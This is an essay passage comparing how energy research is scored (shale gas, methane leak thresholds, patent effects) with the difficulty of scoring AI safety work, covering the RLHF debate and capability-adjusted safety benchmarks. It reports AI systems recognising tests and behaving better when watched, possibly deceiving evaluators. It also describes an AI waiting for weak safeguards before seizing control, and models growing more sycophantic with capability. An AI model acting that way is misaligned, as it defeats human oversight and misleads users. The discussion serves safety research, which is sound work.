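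The National Research Council committee did not put a monetary value on knowledge. For a programme on advanced gas turbines, for example, it listed better ways of making ceramics and cooling turbine parts, and a better understanding of how sulphur affects protective coatings. It said no defensible measure existed for valuing everything the programmes had produced. The omission hardly affects the verdict on efficiency research as a whole, because the realized benefits already exceed the cost. It matters more for the early fossil programmes. Anyone who defends those programmes on economic grounds alone has to believe that the options and knowledge they left behind were worth at least $2.6 billion, and the table cannot show whether they were.

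The committee also found no reliable way to calculate the department's share of the credit in most cases, because companies and other agencies had contributed to most of the projects. Instead, it described what would not have happened without the department and made a conservative judgement. It could still correct some exaggerated claims, such as the department's claim about the energy saved by the coated windows, which ignored the next-best technology that builders could have used.

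Later evaluators narrowed the question, as in the 2010 study of solar power, or adapted the method to make forecasts. In 2005, a second committee used panels of experts and three scenarios for the world economy to forecast the benefits of research still under way. Economists have also tried to determine why clean technologies became cheaper. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik that public and private research accounted for about 60% of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012. To convert that into tonnes of emissions avoided, an analyst would have to estimate how many panels people bought because of the lower price, and what those panels replaced.

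### Shale gas and methane leaks

One of the fossil energy programmes in the 2001 study concerned gas in the shale formations of the eastern United States. The committee credited it with economic and environmental benefits, but the largest consequences of shale gas came later. Between 2007 and 2018, as companies improved horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, American shale gas production grew more than twelvefold. Gas overtook coal as the country's main fuel for electricity. A gas plant emits less than half as much CO2 per kilowatt-hour as a coal plant, but there are two serious objections to scoring the switch as a clear success for the climate.

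Natural gas wells and pipelines leak. The gas is mostly methane, so each kilogram that escapes causes far more warming than the CO2 from burning it. We can use the two power stations from the previous section to calculate how much gas would have to leak to cancel its advantage.

The gas plant is 55% efficient, so it needs 3.6 ÷ 0.55, or 6.55 megajoules of gas, to produce a kilowatt-hour. Methane contains about 50 megajoules per kilogram, so the plant burns 131 grams. It emits 367 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and the coal plant emits 896, a difference of 529 grams. Over 100 years, a gram of methane counts as 29.8 grams of CO2, so a leak of 529 ÷ 29.8, or 17.8 grams, would cancel the gas plant's advantage. The industry would have to produce 148.8 grams to deliver 131, so the leak would be 12% of production. Over 20 years, a gram of methane counts as 82.5 grams of CO2, so the break-even leak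 is only 6.4 grams, or 4.7% of production.

These thresholds depend on the efficiency of the plants. With UNECE's lower efficiencies of 36.8% for coal and 50.2% for gas, they fall to about 11% and 4.2%. In a heating boiler that is equally efficient with either fuel, gas loses the efficiency advantage it has in power plants, and the thresholds are about 6% and 2.3%. The calculation leaves out the methane that escapes from coal mines, and including it would raise all of these thresholds.

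UNECE assumed small leaks in its life-cycle figures for European gas: 0.5% at extraction in Russia, 0.28% in transmission from there and 0.019% in transmission within Europe. Researchers who measured American leaks found more. In 2018 Ramón Alvarez and colleagues estimated that the American oil and gas industry lost about 2.3% of the gas it produced, some 60% more than the official inventory implied. In 2024 Evan Sherwin and colleagues published nearly a million aerial measurements of American sites, which showed losses ranging from less than 1% of production in one region to more than 9% in another. The region with the highest losses produced mainly oil, so one could argue that part of the leakage should be attributed to the oil.

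At a leak rate of 2.3%, the industry loses 3.1 grams of methane for each kilowatt-hour from the gas plant. This raises the plant's score from 367 grams to about 460 over 100 years, or 620 over 20 years, still well below coal's 896. Gas from the leakiest region would do more harm than coal over 20 years but not over 100. So the measurements show that gas is much less clean than its chimney emissions alone would indicate, but they do not support a general claim that American gas power is worse than coal. Official figures are still changing, and the IEA (2025) revised its emission factors for gas supply using estimates that took account of measurement studies and large leaks detected by satellite.

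### Shale gas and clean innovation

The other objection is that cheap gas competes with wind and solar as well as coal, which gives inventors less reason to improve them. Acemoglu and colleagues examine this with an economic model of American electricity. It extends the 2012 model from the first section, in which scientists work on the technology with the larger market, to cover coal, gas and clean energy. Scientists can improve either clean or fossil power plants, and any fossil improvement applies to both coal and gas plants. The economists represent the shale boom as a doubling of productivity in gas extraction and compare the results with a simulation without the boom.

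At first, the boom reduces emissions. Gas replaces coal, and CO2 per kilowatt-hour falls by 11.5%. But electricity also becomes cheaper, so people use 8.0% more of it. Total emissions therefore fall by about 4.5% (0.885 × 1.080 = 0.956). The fall ranges from 2.4% to 6.5% under other plausible assumptions about how easily one fuel can replace another and how strongly people respond to cheaper electricity.

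Acemoglu and colleagues compare the 11.5% with an actual fall of 11.4% in the sector's emissions between 2006–10 and 2011–15. But the 11.5% is a fall in emissions per kilowatt-hour, and total emissions in the model fall by only 4.5%, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Either other changes over those years account for the difference, or the model exaggerates how much extra electricity people used.

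The benefit later reverses. Cheaper gas makes improvements to fossil plants more profitable, so scientists move away from clean energy, and the shift reinforces itself. By about 2023, annual emissions in the model are higher than they would have been without the boom, and by 2100 they are 30 to 35% higher. A saving of 4.5% a year for twelve years adds up to about half a year's emissions. If emissions without the boom stayed roughly constant, a 30% excess would cancel that saving in less than two years.

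In the model, the boom keeps the economy from ever completing its move away from fossil fuels unless clean energy gets new support. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a fossil-fuel trap. With the subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the economy escapes the trap but completes the move much later than it would have without the boom. The boom costs Americans the equivalent of 1.5% of yearly consumption without the act, and about 0.4% with it. The second figure assumes permanent subsidies, but Congress cut back the act's credits for wind and solar power in July 2025. With higher carbon taxes and larger clean-energy subsidies, the same gas could have made the country considerably better off.

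The evidence that gas diverted inventors comes from patents. American inventors' applications for clean electricity patents fell from 2,955 in 2009 to 860 in 2016, and renewable energy's share of all American patents fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. Acemoglu and colleagues also compared gas prices with patents in up to 32 countries from 1978 to 2016. When gas prices were 1% higher, the ratio of clean to fossil patents was about 0.25% higher two years later.

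This is a correlation, and it may not be strong enough to explain the whole decline. It implies that if the price of gas halved, the ratio of clean to fossil patents would fall by about 16%. The American ratio fell by 31%, from 1.47 in 2006–10 to 1.02 in 2011–15. The statistical method removes changes that affected every country at once, including any worldwide response to cheap American gas, so the true effect could be larger. But clean patents also fell in France, Germany and China. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that inventors may have used up the easier ideas. Another possibility is that Chinese competition discouraged solar research elsewhere, but they think this is unlikely to be the main cause because American wind patents declined as well.

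The long-run result also depends on several simplifications. In the model, the number of scientists is fixed, so each one who works on fossil fuels is one fewer working on clean energy. They choose their work by current profits, not by what they expect to earn decades later. Clean power becomes cheaper only through their research, while in reality manufacturers also learn to make panels more cheaply as they produce more of them. If a subsidy in China lowers the price of panels in Texas, the American boom does less lasting harm than the model implies. Acemoglu and colleagues warn against reading their results as predictions, and name Chinese production as an influence they left out.

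Other omissions could make the boom look less harmful than it is. The benchmark assumes that the boom doesn't affect emissions outside American electricity. When the economists let it influence energy elsewhere, its long-run harm can increase. They also leave methane out of the main calculation. They cite a government analysis in which including leaks barely changes the ratio of coal's emissions to gas's, but acknowledge that gas would do more harm if that analysis underestimates its leaks.

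### Which measurements would settle the dispute

Measuring emissions in tonnes of CO2-equivalent lets people work out which facts matter to the argument about shale gas, and how much, although it cannot show what would have happened without the gas. Anyone who thinks leaks make gas power worse than coal must believe that they exceed about 12% of production, or 4.7% over the shorter period. Aircraft and satellites can measure the leaks. If the dispute is whether gas replaced coal or wind in a particular year, power companies have hourly records of what each plant produced.

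The effect on innovation is harder to check, but other researchers can test predictions that follow from Acemoglu and colleagues' argument. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European gas prices rose steeply. On their estimate, a country where the price doubled should see its ratio of clean to fossil patents rise by about 19% after two years, compared with a similar country where the price did not change. If patent records show no such difference, the long-run case against shale gas weakens. A large difference would strengthen it, though critics could still object that patents are a poor guide to how cheap clean power becomes. People who disagree about training on human feedback cannot derive a similar test, because they have no comparable figure for danger.

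Measurements would not settle everything. Two people could accept the same leak rate and still disagree about whether to count warming over 20 years or 100. No record will show how American clean energy would have developed without the boom. Acemoglu (2023) makes a related distinction in *Distorted Innovation*, an earlier study of how markets misdirect research. He writes that economists can in principle measure the harm a technology does to third parties, so a government can correct for it without picking winning technologies. He thinks it is harder to judge objectively whether an untried approach would have succeeded, or whether researchers' enthusiasm for a subject is only a fad.

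## Why AI research has no agreed unit of risk

To score a line of AI research as analysts score a wind farm, one would need to know how it changed the chance of a catastrophe:

effect on risk = probability of catastrophe with the research − probability of catastrophe without it

Catastrophe could mean many things, but suppose it means an event that kills a large part of humanity or permanently deprives people of control over their future. If the chance of catastrophe before 2100 is 10% with a training method and 11% without it, the method's effect is −1 percentage point, which means it makes the world safer.

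Nobody can measure either of these probabilities, whereas an analyst estimating avoided emissions can at least measure one of the two terms. There are five main obstacles, and energy analysts have faced some version of each and often found a way around it.

### Catastrophes don't repeat

If a forecaster often gives a 10% chance of rain, we can look back over a few hundred of those days and see whether it rained on about a tenth of them. A catastrophe from AI would happen once or not at all. Suppose one researcher believes that a method lowered the risk from 10% to 9%, and another believes that it did nothing. If 2100 arrives safely, the first researcher gave that outcome a 91% chance and the second gave it 90%, so it hardly favours either of them. To tell 9% from 10% by experiment, a statistician would need about 13,500 worlds with the method and as many without it. (This allows a four-in-five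 chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.)

Climate scientists also cannot rerun the twentieth century without coal, but they can say roughly what a tonne of CO2 does because they can study the physics in pieces, for example by measuring in a laboratory how the gas absorbs heat. Severe nuclear reactor accidents are too rare to give a reliable rate for each design, so engineers break an accident into steps and estimate the chance of each. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators fail in one of every 100 such outages, and operators fail to restore cooling in one of every 50 of those cases, the plant will have this accident about once in 100,000 years.

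So rarity alone doesn't rule out a score. AI researchers could also divide a catastrophe into steps, but they haven't agreed on the steps and have no long record of how often each one occurs. The reactor calculation also works because generators don't fail deliberately. An AI system capable of taking control from people might wait to do so until several safeguards were weak at once. Multiplying the separate failure rates would then understate the danger.

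### Adding up different catastrophes

People worry about different risks from AI. Misuse means deliberately using AI to do great harm, for example by designing a weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims of their own and people cannot stop them. Concentration of power means that a small group uses AI to dominate everyone else. Research can reduce one of these risks and increase another.

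Imagine a method that cuts the risk from loss of control by a fifth and raises the risk from misuse by a tenth. Anna and Ben both accept these figures, but they start from different estimates of the two risks:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, without the method | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Anna, with the method | 8% | 5.5% | 13.5% |
| Ben, without the method | 2% | 10% | 12% |
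| Ben, with the method | 1.6% | 11% | 12.6% |

The total falls by 1.5 points on Anna's estimates and rises by 0.6 on Ben's. (Adding the columns assumes that the two catastrophes wouldn't both happen.) If *L* is the risk from loss of control and *M* the risk from misuse, the change in the total is 0.1*M* − 0.2*L*. The method therefore lowers the total if misuse is less than twice as likely as loss of control, and raises it if misuse is more than twice as likely. Anna and Ben could agree on the results of every experiment with the method and still disagree about whether to fund it.

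They might also think one catastrophe would be worse than the other. If Ben counts loss of control as more than two and a half times as bad as misuse, he will agree with Anna. Anna might change her mind too if she considered concentration of power, because a method that makes AI more obedient could also make it more useful to a would-be dictator. If she puts that risk at 6% and thinks the method raises it by a quarter, the increase cancels her 1.5-point gain.

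Governments settled a similar problem, how to weigh methane against CO2, by agreeing to compare the gases' heating effects over 100 years. Scientists have measured those effects. AI researchers could also agree on how much worse one catastrophe is than another, but Anna and Ben would still have different values of *L* and *M*, and no measurements to settle them.

They could still report the effects separately, as the National Research Council committee did with economic, environmental and security benefits. For example, they could report that a piece of research lowers the risk of loss of control by a fifth and raises the risk of misuse by a tenth. That score is useful, and both of them accept it. But for real research, nobody knows these two numbers either.

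### Research that serves both aims

Interpretability research, like training on human feedback, can serve both safety and capabilities. Researchers in this field try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Their work might help people detect a dangerous system, but *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* predicts that it will first reveal inefficiencies in the design, which developers will fix to make their systems more capable.

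Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) describes how, in 2021, his OpenAI colleague John Schulman was working on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. Schulman argued that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several researchers joined the project because they cared about safety. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which one member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

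Energy research often has two effects as well. Suppose engineers design a petrol engine that uses 20% less fuel per kilometre, and people respond to the cheaper travel by driving 10% more. Total fuel use is 0.8 × 1.1, or 88% of what it was, so the engine cuts emissions by 12%. We can combine the two effects because both change the number of litres burned. With WebGPT, one effect would be a lower rate of false answers and the other would be faster progress toward more powerful AI, and no one has a way to convert the two into a common unit.

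A safety project therefore isn't a failure just because it also made AI more capable. The head of Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check, made this point in reply to Ngo. He argued that many of the most obvious faults in AI products are safety faults, so almost any progress in fixing them will help sell the products. He wanted the harm weighed against the benefit.

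### Timing and who benefits

That weighing depends on whether it is bad for powerful AI to arrive sooner. Most safety researchers assume it is, because they would have less time to prepare. Others worry about an overhang, a stock of unused ingredients for AI, such as computer chips or ideas, that somebody could suddenly exploit. On this view, steady progress now uses up the stock and makes later progress slower and easier to manage. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, writes that he would much rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. If it cost only $1 billion, he thinks, developers could increase their spending much faster afterwards.

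Ngo replies that faster progress now usually means faster progress later, because people have more time to build on it. An overhang reverses this only if some other ingredient is scarce enough to hold developers back. He complains that people would defend speeding up whichever ingredient they worked on and assume that another would stay scarce. He recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that better algorithms would relieve an overhang of chips. Ngo then learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories.

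The answer also depends on who uses the research. Suppose a safety method helps one company sell more. The company's lead might reduce risk if it is more careful than its rivals, but might increase risk if they hurry to catch up. The Anthropic team leader suggests asking whether it would be good for every developer to have the result. This avoids assuming which company deserves to win, though he admits that he now publishes less of his work, partly for commercial reasons. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* thinks the reasoning is so loose that people can reach any conclusion they like, and will usually decide that their own work does good.

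Shale gas is a fair comparison, since its long-run effect also depends on how inventors respond to cheap gas, which is disputed. But both sides of that dispute can count each year's emissions, and they agree that more emissions are worse. In AI, people disagree about whether a year of faster progress is harmful or beneficial.

### Systems that recognise a test

Researchers could also try to measure risk by testing AI systems directly. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wishes this were like testing cars, where a crash in a laboratory gives a good idea of what would happen on the road. He thinks direct testing works for some harms, such as toxic language, but less well for deception. If developers change how they train a system and then catch it deceiving them less often, it may have become more honest, or it may have become better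 at deceiving them or at judging when they would catch it.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Developers and outside testers have reported that advanced models sometimes write in their reasoning, before answering, that a situation looks artificial or that someone is probably evaluating them. In some experiments, models misbehaved less often when they treated the situation as a test. They may have learned in training that certain odd situations call for caution, so this doesn't mean that they have hidden plans. But a good result may partly reflect how unrealistic the test was, and scores can improve from one model to the next without any change in how the models behave in use.

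Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently in tests, and Karnofsky guesses that regulators found out by testing cars on the road and working out what the software did. Both methods are hard to apply to AI. Researchers can make a test more realistic, but nobody can safely give an AI system a real opportunity to seize power to see what it does. Interpretability may one day let researchers inspect a system's reasoning directly, but they now understand little of what happens inside a large model. Governments could also check CO2 from cars against national fuel sales, but there is no such total for AI risk.

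He adds another difficulty, which would remain even if no system ever recognised that it was being tested. Today's systems may be too limited to show the behaviour that researchers most want to study. Just as some treatments work in mice but not in people, a method could be safe in every system that exists when someone scores it and fail in a later one.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

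The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in text from the internet. Such a model contains a great deal of knowledge but often doesn't do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to its model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

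They worked in three stages. A team of 40 contractors first wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers of this kind. The contractors then ranked different answers that the model gave to the same prompt, using about 33,000 prompts in all. From these rankings, OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score. The scores have a simple meaning:

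chance that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 50%, and if A scores 2 higher, it is 88%. In the last stage, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. Nobody had to write a formula for a good answer, because the reward model had learned to predict what the contractors liked.

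RLHF began as safety work. Since 2015, Christiano had wanted to align AI by having people judge its actions, and to extend this later to actions too complicated for people to judge unaided. When he joined OpenAI in 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. He considered simulating the judgements, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that an experiment with real people would be more convincing. The first experiments trained simple simulated robots and systems that played Atari games, and within two years researchers were using the method on language models.

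Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it. In tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. It did no better on two tests of social bias.

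These results are hard to divide between safety and capabilities, and RLHF even had opposite effects on two reasonable measures of capability. The model got slightly worse on some standard tests of reading and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the original training. But if capability means doing what customers want, RLHF improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size did, in the contractors' judgement.

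### The argument over ChatGPT

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023, and its analysts could not recall a consumer internet service that had grown faster. Google and Microsoft hurried to compete. Some people who worried about AI concluded that RLHF, a safety method, had started a race between AI companies.

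Christiano defended his work that month. He argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder problems until they had tried the simple solution, and that more ambitious methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need the same parts. He thought companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was worth money, and that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well. He later guessed that he had been among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

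Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, thought this was far too low. In his view, RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and ChatGPT had an effect comparable to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found that figure unreasonable until Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano then agreed that a 2 to 5% increase was plausible, and estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would come one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building very powerful systems.

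After a long argument, Habryka's and Christiano's estimates of ChatGPT's effect still differed by a factor of between two and sixteen. That gap is not large for this subject, and economists' estimates of the damage from a tonne of CO2 have varied nearly as much. But the two still had to decide how much of ChatGPT's effect to attribute to RLHF. Habryka said at least half, while Christiano gave more of the credit to the chat format, easy access, and progress in the underlying models that the public hadn't noticed.

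There is some evidence on this question, but none of it is conclusive. OpenAI had released two similar models, one with RLHF and one without, and Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in early 2023, apparently after training without RLHF. Habryka took this as a sign that companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell, but others replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

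Ngo cites InstructGPT against Christiano but misreads one of its results. Ouyang and colleagues report that the small InstructGPT model beat the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had not been trained on good examples. Ngo takes the larger model to have had that training, which would suggest that examples are a poor substitute for RLHF. A better figure for his purpose is that contractors preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only on examples 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but it does not show how many fewer people would have used ChatGPT without it. The contractors had also supplied the judgements that InstructGPT learned from, though a separate group who had not done so preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

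Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway is harder to assess. Habryka pointed out that no other company focused on capabilities had a comparable system except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Ngo later extended the point to DeepMind, where Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, helped start the company's first large language model and then led the work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. Safety researchers at all three companies could argue that others would do the work anyway, but those others were often safety researchers too.

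Unlike the emissions of power stations, the separate effects of research groups may not add up to a total, which is a problem for any score. Suppose that each of three groups would have developed RLHF within a month of the others. Losing all three might have slowed progress by years, but losing only one would have slowed it by a month at most, so each group could truthfully say that it made little difference.

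Another critic rejected Christiano's defence, arguing that his work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently has real effects even if it would have happened eventually, and that the size of the harms has to be weighed against the size of the benefits. The AI safety company Conjecture criticised the same defence in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that the dangers of advancing capabilities are much greater than they appear, and that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify advancing them.

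By 2026 critics had several more years of evidence. Ngo disputes the claimed benefits as well as criticizing the costs. Christiano and others had presented RLHF as a first step toward better ways to supervise AI, but according to Ngo, "To a first approximation, this next thing never came." He says Anthropic instead handed more and more supervision to AI systems. He concludes that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. But he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to do that calculation. He mainly accuses people with money and prestige at stake of picking the counterfactuals that suited them.

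The Anthropic team leader, who said he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, asked Ngo for a more careful account of the benefits. He argued that today's AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and that they produce readable reasoning that people can monitor. He thought safety work had probably helped. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than he expected but attributed most of this to luck. He said a proper account of the benefits would require counterfactuals that nobody can reliably evaluate. Both men have reasons to see the record as they do, because the team leader has a career in this work and Ngo has publicly broken with it.

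### Which observation would settle it

We can separate the questions with a rough formula:

effect of RLHF on risk = weeks of acceleration × added risk per week − risk removed by better safety methods

An experiment could help estimate the number of weeks. A company could train two versions of the same model, one with RLHF and one with example conversations alone, assign users to them at random in the same chat window, and compare how many people kept using each. If there were little difference, Christiano's claim that RLHF mattered little commercially would look much stronger. The experiment would not show how investors would have reacted in 2022, but it would narrow the range of estimates.

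The other terms are even harder to estimate. Suppose an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Then Christiano's one to four weeks for ChatGPT would have added 0.02 to 0.08 points of risk, and Habryka's eight to sixteen weeks 0.15 to 0.31. On either estimate, RLHF and the work that followed it did more good than harm if they removed half a point of risk, but more harm than good if they removed only a hundredth, unless RLHF deserves only a small part of the blame for ChatGPT. No test can distinguish half a point from a hundredth. Someone who believes in the overhang might also think that an earlier start reduced the risk, which would change the sign of the first term.

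It would be more practical to test the methods that were supposed to follow RLHF. Researchers could plant errors in work too difficult for human reviewers to check alone, then see whether a method developed from RLHF helps the reviewers find them. Repeated success, especially with more capable systems, would support Christiano's case that RLHF was a first step worth taking. If such methods kept failing while RLHF continued to improve products, Ngo's case would be stronger. Neither result would give a number for risk, but both sides could say in advance which one they expected.

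### Researchers who doubt their own work

Some researchers doubt they can know whether their own work helps or harms. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Luc Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) quotes a podcast interview in which Karnofsky discusses the odds that his work does more good than harm. "I tend to think it's worse than 51⁄49," he says, and he expects the odds to move closer to even as people learn about considerations they had missed. He is still excited to work on AI safety, but accepts that his overall impact may be negative.

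Odds like these greatly reduce a project's expected benefit. If a project has a 51% chance of lowering risk by one percentage point and a 49% chance of raising it by one, the expected reduction is 0.51 − 0.49, or 0.02 points. Taking the bet might still be reasonable, since even 0.02 points of a very large harm matters, but a slight error in judging the odds would make it a bad one. Brinkman and colleagues also report that Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for similar reasons. They warn of "hidden failure", in which a project has users, citations and funding but does no good, or does harm, without anyone noticing.

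Irving, who helped bring RLHF to two companies, later left to work for the British government's AI institute. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he says safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up progress. He thought the arguments for doing this work were correct in many cases, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

Others have tried to avoid the problem by keeping ideas to themselves. In a reply to Ngo, a researcher from a Prague group that studies complex AI systems wrote that they had realized in early 2023 that language models would do better with space to write out their thoughts. They didn't publish the idea because they thought it would advance capabilities, and they worked on theory instead. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Withholding the idea may have delayed other developers a little or not at all, and the researcher noted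 that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take.

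## Safety scores adjusted for capability

Researchers cannot measure how a training method changes the chance of a catastrophe, but they can measure how it changes a model's answers. They do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. There are more than 200 safety benchmarks, on subjects from racial bias to help with weapons, and AI companies often report their models' scores at release. But a more capable model may score better simply because it understands the questions better. To find out what safety research contributed, researchers would have to subtract the improvement that came from capability.

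### The balance between safety and capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed judging safety research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and skill at reasoning or planning. They think greater capability has a mixed effect on safety, because a more capable model can more easily avoid accidents but can also do more damage if it goes wrong or someone misuses it. Similarly, a knowledgeable and quick-witted person is not necessarily honest or kind.

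A researcher who wants to improve model A's score on a safety test might produce model B, which scores higher on safety but is no more capable, or model C, which scores higher on both safety and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika call model C's extra capability a capabilities externality. They prefer model B because nobody knows whether that extra capability will help or harm.

They give examples of research that produces models like C. Training a model to satisfy users makes it more capable, because users prefer capable models. Making a model more truthful can mean improving its accuracy, its calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right) or its honesty. Accuracy is a capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

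Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend testing how a new safety method affects both safety and a standard measure of capability, such as recognising objects in photographs. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike anything in its training data. Ordinary image models that are more accurate also detect anomalies better. But some methods improve detection while hardly changing accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count these as real progress on safety.

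One objection is that safety researchers need more capable systems to study the problems those systems will cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can study plenty of neglected problems on existing systems, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway. Christiano would have had trouble accepting this, since he defended human feedback partly as a necessary step toward harder problems. Another objection is that a company with good motives should race ahead of its rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any company could keep such a lead, and think the resources would reduce risk more if spent on safety research.

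Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak loosely of a "safety-capabilities ratio", but a literal ratio would not work because test scores, unlike tonnes of CO2, usually have no true zero. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 40 has a ratio of 2, which is higher than the 1.8 of a model with scores of 90 and 50. If someone relabels the capability scale to run from 100 to 200 instead of 0 to 100, the ratios become 0.57 and 0.60, and the second model ranks higher.

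### How much of a safety score is capability

Two years later, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote, applied the idea to the benchmarks themselves. Safetywashing means presenting an improvement in general capability as progress on safety. Companies may do it to look responsible, and researchers to win grants, which is close to what had worried Open Philanthropy's staff in 2017. Ren and colleagues wanted to know which benchmarks make it easy.

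They began with a table of results, which they call the benchmark matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each capability test. The 12 tests included school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They made one table for 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and another for 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. They then rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with widely spread scores would not dominate.

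Next they reduced each row to a single number:

capability score = *w*₁ × result on test 1 + *w*₂ × result on test 2 + … + *w*₁₂ × result on test 12

Principal component analysis, a standard technique, chooses the weights *w* that spread the models out as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. These weights define the first principal component. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single score on this component captures most of the differences between them. The component accounted for 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models. The chat models' scores ranged from about −7.6 for a very small Qwen model to about 4.9 for a large model from the French company Mistral. Zero is the group's average, so a score only measures a model relative to the others in its group.

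Finally, they compared the models' order by capability with their order on each safety benchmark, after arranging every benchmark so that a higher score means safer. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for *n* models without ties is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences between their ranks add up to 4, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8. The correlation ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite orders.

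As a guide to what counts as high, Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. Their capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another in chat models. They treat anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
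|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about long texts | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognises everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resists jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
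| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore announce progress on ethics or truthfulness after training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

Other scores got worse as capability rose. More capable models were more sycophantic, among both chat and base models. They also did worse on the weapons test, WMDP, which covers hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. This is partly a matter of definition, because Ren and colleagues reversed the WMDP scores so that knowing more counts as less safe. A model that learns more about everything will do worse unless its developer removes the hazardous knowledge or trains the model not to reveal it. But the negative correlation still shows that the same increase in capability can make a model safer by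 one test and more dangerous by another.

Ren and colleagues think that researchers cannot work out these correlations by argument. The correlation with capability was about 0.82 for ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models. It was negative for all three kinds of jailbreak, even though jailbreaks are also attempts to make a model fail.

Even the formula for a score can matter. The Brier score, a common way of checking calibration, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In a simple case where each model always states the same confidence:

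| Model | Right answers | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well calibrated | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
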